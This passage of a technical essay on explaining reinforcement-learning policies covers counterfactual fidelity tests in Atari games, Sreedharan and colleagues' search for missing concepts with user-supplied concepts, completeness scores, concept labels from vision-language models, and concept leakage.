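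| Ball | Enemy's paddle | Target that follows the enemy | Surrogate that follows the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | above | up | up |
| below | below | down | down |
| above | below | down | up |
| below | above | up | down |

Ordinary games consist almost entirely of states like those in the top two rows, where the policies agree. Moving the enemy's paddle while leaving the ball alone produces the bottom two, where they always disagree. To put a number on this, one can compute fidelity on the changed states:

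$$F_v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(\phi(s_v)) = \pi(s_v)\},$$

where $s_v$ is the state $s$ with variable $v$ changed. A surrogate with high ordinary fidelity and low $F_v$ is probably using a stand-in for $v$.

The same test would expose the misleading explanations of the bail model. Changing only the race in a defendant's record would change the black box's output for some defendants, but never the output of Explanations 1 and 3, because they don't use race.

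Studies of altered games mostly compare scores, but comparing actions is more informative. In a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, Blüml and colleagues found that the score of the screen-based PPO agent fell from 13,525 to 0. This shows that the agent can't walk to the joey even when nothing is in its way. But the drop in score doesn't show which features the agent's actions depend on, since removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them.

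Scores can also make the wrong surrogate look better. Decision trees from SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 altered games, while the screen-based networks usually lost far more. But a tree meant to explain a screen-based network should fail wherever the network fails.

If a network takes the screen as input, the analyst has to change the image itself. Many Atari agents take the last four frames together, so the analyst has to move the enemy's paddle in all four, or it will seem to jump. JAXtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, makes this fairly easy. It draws each frame from a list of variables, so a researcher can change one between two steps of the game.

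### Where the test is impossible

If only recordings are available, as when a company publishes driving logs but gives no access to the policy, researchers can't test what the policy would have done in a changed state. They can instead measure fidelity only on recorded states where the two features disagree. Recordings of Pong would include some of these states because the enemy paddle lags slightly behind the ball, but the training levels of CoinRun have none.

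In other cases the policy is available but researchers can't change the variable in the simulator, as with the ladders in Kangaroo before JAXtari. Even now the test doesn't work for agents trained on the original game. Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences between two versions of a game prevent a network trained on one from working on the other, so a researcher has to train a new agent in JAXtari and test that.

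Some variables can't change alone. To change a car's distance to the next junction, the analyst has to move either the car or the junction. Moving the car also changes its distance to every other vehicle. Moving the junction avoids this, but it may alter which vehicles are about to join the road.

A changed state may also be impossible in the real game. A state in which the ball is at the top of the screen and moving toward the agent while the enemy is at the bottom did not occur in training, so the network's action there may have little to do with how it normally plays. Smaller changes, such as moving the enemy's paddle by a few pixels, are safer because they stay within the range that occurs in real games. Delfosse and colleagues raise a related problem with changing the rules of a game. Some modifications change the goal or the best way to play, which makes a lower score hard to interpret.

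A negative result can mislead too. Suppose a policy follows the ball but switches to following the enemy's paddle whenever the ball flickers out of view. Moving that paddle while the ball is visible has no effect, so the analyst might conclude that the policy ignores the enemy. To find the dependence, the analyst would have to move the paddle while the ball is hidden.

The test also requires the analyst to suspect the right variable. Pong has so few objects that an analyst could change every position in turn. A road with dozens of vehicles has far more variables and combinations to try, and an analyst who didn't think of junctions when listing the features is unlikely to think of moving one.

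## Asking people for concepts and detecting what is missing

Users may think of features that the analyst overlooked, so some researchers ask them to name the features. This also ensures that the explanation uses words the users understand. But users forget things too, so the method needs a way to detect gaps in their list.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system with such a check. It explains why one particular alternative to the agent's plan would be worse, rather than fitting a surrogate to the whole policy. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The system simulates the user's plan until an action fails, then names an unmet precondition of that action (a condition that must hold for the action to work). Here the precondition is that there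 is no skull on the left.

The preconditions come from a list of concepts such as "the agent is on a ladder". For each concept, a classifier learns from positive and negative examples to detect whether the concept holds in a game state. The program also adds the negation of every concept to the list, since a precondition may require something to be absent.

### Eliminating candidates

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. Sreedharan and colleagues made a version in which pushing works only while a switch is on. Suppose the user's plan fails at "push up", and the list contains "box above", "switch on", "wall on the left" and "empty cell below" (negations are omitted here for simplicity). Only "box above" holds in the failing state, so the other three are candidates for the unmet precondition.

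The program then samples nearby states by taking random actions from states along the two plans, and tries "push up" in each. Whenever the push works, the program eliminates every candidate that doesn't hold in that state, because the push worked without it.

| Sampled state | Push up | Switch on | Wall on the left | Empty cell below | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | yes | yes | no | switch, wall |
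| 2 | fails | no | yes | yes | switch, wall |
| 3 | works | yes | no | yes | switch |

The second state rules out nothing because the push failed there. After the third state, only "switch on" remains, so the explanation is that the push failed because the switch was off.

If nobody had listed the switch, the same samples would eliminate both remaining candidates, and the program would report that the concept list is incomplete. This report is always correct if the detectors are perfect and the precondition is a set of concepts that must all hold, because a true precondition holds in every state where the action works. But the program can fail to detect an incomplete list, because a concept unrelated to pushing can survive if it happened to hold in every successful sample.

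When the user's plan would work but costs more than the agent's, the program looks for concepts that explain the higher cost. In a modified Montezuma's Revenge, attacking the skull costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. The program tries one concept per action, then larger combinations, and reports that the concept list is incomplete if even the largest combinations can't account for the difference.

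### Confidence and confirmation bias

Detectors make mistakes, and a single mistake can eliminate the correct precondition. The detectors for Montezuma's Revenge were right 99.72% of the time on average. If a detector misses a true concept in 0.28% of states, the chance of at least one miss in 100 successful samples is about 24%. With some of the less accurate detectors, the search eliminated the correct precondition and ended with no candidates.

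Sreedharan and colleagues therefore gave each candidate a probability of being a precondition and eliminated it only when this fell below 1%. Let $q$ be the current probability and $p$ the share of nearby states in which the concept holds. If the detectors are perfect, finding the concept in a state where the action works raises the probability to

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + p\,(1-q)}.$$

Starting from $q = 0.5$, a concept that holds in 20% of states reaches a probability of 99% after three successful samples. One that holds in 99.9% of states reaches only about 52% after 100, because it would nearly always be present anyway. This probably explains the low confidence in the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, where the correct preconditions were of the latter kind, such as not being on the rope. Their probabilities averaged about 50%, but the search still found them because it had eliminated everything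 else.

When the detector doesn't find the concept, the probability falls by an amount that depends on the detector's error rate. Suppose the detector errs in 1% of states and the concept holds in half of all states. One apparent absence lowers the probability from 50% to about 2%, and a second in a row would bring it below the cutoff.

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily feed their confirmation bias. If a user suspects that walls matter and lists mostly facts about walls, an explanation can only confirm that suspicion or fail. The confidence estimate is also meant to address this problem, since a minimum confidence level filters out concepts with little support. But the formula considers only two possibilities, that a concept is a precondition or that it is irrelevant. It has no term for a concept that is always present because it accompanies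 an unlisted cause, so such a concept can get a very high score.

### Which concepts people named

For two Sokoban variants, Sreedharan and colleagues asked graduate students to play the game in a browser and then name concepts relevant to particular actions. Six participants produced 25 different concepts for the version with the switch, and seven produced 38 for the version in which pushing the box from certain pink cells costs more.

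The students supplied only the descriptions. The researchers merged duplicates, removed a few descriptions they couldn't understand, and wrote a script to find examples of each remaining concept. They then trained detectors only for concepts with more than 10 positive examples, which left 18 and 32 concepts. That cutoff makes sense for training a classifier, but it could remove a concept that matters only in rare states, as junctions might for a car.

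Encouragingly, both final lists included the concept that explained the failure or the extra cost, but the crucial cells were brightly coloured and the rooms were small. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote the ten concepts for each screen themselves.

In every reported search, the right concept was on the list of candidates. No search was run with that concept removed, so the incompleteness signal was never tested on a concept that was actually missing. The only reported cases of the candidates running out were false alarms caused by detector errors.

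### What the explanations helped people do

Sreedharan and colleagues then tested the explanations on 100 other students. In the first study, 19 of 20 preferred an explanation that named the unmet precondition to one that gave only the failed action and where it failed. They rated their chosen explanation an average of 3.5 out of 5 for completeness. For cost explanations, 16 of 20 preferred the version with concepts according to the main text, but only 14 according to an appendix. With 14, the preference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

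The second study tested whether explanations helped people solve the Sokoban puzzle with the switch. Whenever participants tried an action whose precondition was not met, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the unmet precondition in words, while the other saw an importance map (or saliency map) for a trained agent.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
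|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses, which came from people who had not reported looking at the explanation. A few very slow participants may also account for much of the gap in time. The 95% confidence interval for the saliency group is 134 ± 62 seconds, which would be impossible if everyone had finished within the requested three minutes. The difference in steps is smaller.

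Solving a puzzle tests understanding better than following a printed tree, which is what participants did in the ReShap study. But the participants who solved puzzles learned a rule of the game, that the switch must be on. This rule is true whichever agent is playing, and it doesn't reveal how any agent decides when to use the switch. The comparison also favoured the concept group, since the saliency map highlighted the switch but couldn't show that it had to be on.

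### From one failed action to a whole policy

One could apply the search to a policy by treating states where the target chooses an action as states where that action works. If a user asks why the car didn't brake in some state, the program would look for a concept that is absent in that state but present in every sampled state where the car brakes.

The search fails when either of two concepts can trigger the same action. Suppose the car brakes if a junction is near or if the vehicle ahead is close. Neither concept holds in every braking state, so the search eliminates both and wrongly reports that the list is incomplete.

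Sreedharan and colleagues point out that any condition can be rewritten as a set of either-or statements that must all hold, such as "a junction is near or the vehicle ahead is close". Adding these compounds to the candidates fixes the false alarm. But ten concepts give 59,048 compounds, and 18 give about 387 million. With so many candidates, some will almost certainly survive by chance, and the program will never report a missing concept.

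Pairs of states with the same concept values but different actions are a more direct sign that a concept is missing, as they would be for DRS's candidates. To find such pairs, an analyst needs many recorded states whose concept values match. Eighteen yes-or-no concepts allow 262,144 combinations, so a modest recording may contain none just because few of its states match.

Detector errors also hide conflicts by making matching states look different. The second Sokoban variant has 32 concepts, and its detectors are right 99.34% of the time. If errors are independent, two states that truly match would appear to differ on at least one concept about 34% of the time. Errors can also create false conflicts by making different states look the same.

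Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a score for the whole model that doesn't require exact matches. It measures how much of a classifier's accuracy can be recovered from the concepts alone:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy any predictor can reach using only the concepts, estimated in practice by training a flexible model on them. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, an XOR problem with many features, the score is 1 with all the features as concepts but 0 if a single one is missing. They suggest asking users for more concepts when the score is low.

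For a surrogate, accuracy would mean agreement with the target's actions, so $A_{\text{model}}$ would be 1. The score is then a rescaled result of the test that fits a flexible model to the same features. Like average fidelity, it can hide errors concentrated near junctions, so an analyst would have to compute it separately for different parts of the road.

No version of the signal reveals a missing concept if the list includes a feature that stands in for it. If there is a road sign before every junction in the recordings, and the user lists "sign ahead" but not "junction ahead", there are no conflicts and the completeness score is high. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, expect most initial concept lists to be incomplete. They warn that a system interpreting human input may settle on a hypothesis that uses existing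 concepts when it needs a new one. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about what it has learned, but this would not identify the missing concept.

### Finding the missing concept

When a program reports a missing concept, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest highlighting the important parts of the state with a saliency map, asking the user for relevant concepts, and testing each suggestion. For a surrogate, an analyst could show users two aliased states side by side and ask what differs between them. This is much easier to answer than a question about everything that might matter to a driver.

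A new concept also needs a detector, and a rare concept needs many labelled states before it has enough positive examples. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by having the user say how the new concept relates to one the system can already detect. In the paper's Minecraft-like game, a user wants the agent to stay out of a storage area, but the system has no detector for it. The user explains that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder, which the system can already detect. The program finds moments when the agent has just acquired the ladder and shows the user the states immediately before them to label. The method relies on the user noticing that they need a new concept to express a preference, but someone reading a surrogate may have nothing to alert them to a missing concept.

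The search for missing concepts can also be automated. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) describes a bird classifier that searches for extra concepts when the user's list is not enough to recover the original model's performance. One pool of candidates came from asking a language model for the ten most important features of each species. For the yellow-breasted chat, the first concepts found included "tree" and "melodious song". The paper describes this as potentially helpful for discovering new knowledge. But a photograph can't show a song, so that concept must be standing in for something visible. Adding it may improve the classifier's accuracy, but the label misdescribes the image features the classifier uses.

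Users may not have a word for what a policy responds to when it plays better than people. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that such systems might have to teach people new concepts.

### Labels from vision-language models

Labelling concepts by hand becomes impractical when an agent learns from images and its policy uses only concepts, because the agent needs concept values in every state it encounters. One earlier method needed between 1 and 15 million labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number to between 300 and 5,000 in five environments, with almost no loss of return.

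LICORICE alternates between training the detectors and training the policy, so that the labelled states come from what the improving agent encounters. It keeps only a random 2% to 10% of these states, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. It then trains five detectors and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most. If three detectors classify a door as open and two classify it as closed, the disagreement is 2/5. This improves the detectors for listed concepts efficiently, but it can't reveal an unlisted concept, because there are no detectors of that concept to compare.

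Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a model that interprets images and text, to supply the labels. The agents then reached 83% and 88% of the maximum return in two small grid worlds, but less than 25% in CartPole, Boxing and Pong. Even in the grid world with a key and a door, 38% of GPT-4o's labels for whether the door was open were wrong. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

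An agent could earn a high return even when its concept values were often wrong. With 1,000 accurate labels in Pong, the agent earned 99% of the maximum return, although its detectors gave the wrong value 65% of the time. Many of these errors may have been small, since a ball position one pixel off counted as wrong. Even so, the concept values would often have misinformed someone reading them.

Ye and colleagues chose the concepts for all five environments themselves. In the grid worlds, they included whether the agent can move in each direction, which accounts for walls. They call concept design a separate, important problem and suggest that people and vision-language models might work on it together.

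*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of objects. A language model takes a description of a robot's task, such as "Open the microwave door", and returns a list of relevant objects, here the door handle. A vision-language model then marks the pixels where the object appears, without human labels. The robot's network learns to reproduce these masks, and the robot gets extra reward for visiting states where the network still reproduces them poorly, which encourages it to explore around the object.

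The masks varied greatly in quality. Mao and colleagues scored each mask by dividing the area it shared with the correct mask by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The average score was 0.910 for lifting a block but only 0.007 for turning a stove knob, yet the robot still turned the knob in 77% of attempts. Tolerating bad masks helps when training a robot, but it means that the robot's success is no evidence that the object labels are right.

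The object list would also be a risky starting point for a surrogate because, like the features a language model might suggest for Kangaroo, it reflects the task rather than what the agent learned.

### When detectors carry more than their names say

A short concept list can also corrupt the concepts on it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) discusses incomplete concept sets mainly as one possible cause of leakage, the extra information in concept values that may have helped DRS in Pong. If the list is too small for the task and the detectors are trained together with the rest of the model, they can learn to encode the missing information. A detector named "vehicle ahead is close" might then also respond to junctions, because this helps to predict braking.

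Leakage would make the completeness score unreliable. A flexible model could predict the car's braking from the detector's output, so the list would appear complete even though it has no concept for junctions. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this particular cause of leakage by training their detectors only on examples of each concept.

Even a separately trained detector may respond to the wrong thing. Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still produced a value for it. The models had presumably learned to infer the concept from the rest of the image.

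The survey's remedies include adding features that the model learns for itself and letting some information bypass the concepts. Either could raise a surrogate's fidelity, but the reader would not know what the extra information meant. These remedies could be more useful for detecting missing concepts. If adding a few unnamed features raises a surrogate's agreement with the target policy near junctions from 50% to 95%, the named concepts lack something that matters there, or at least lack it in a form the surrogate can use.
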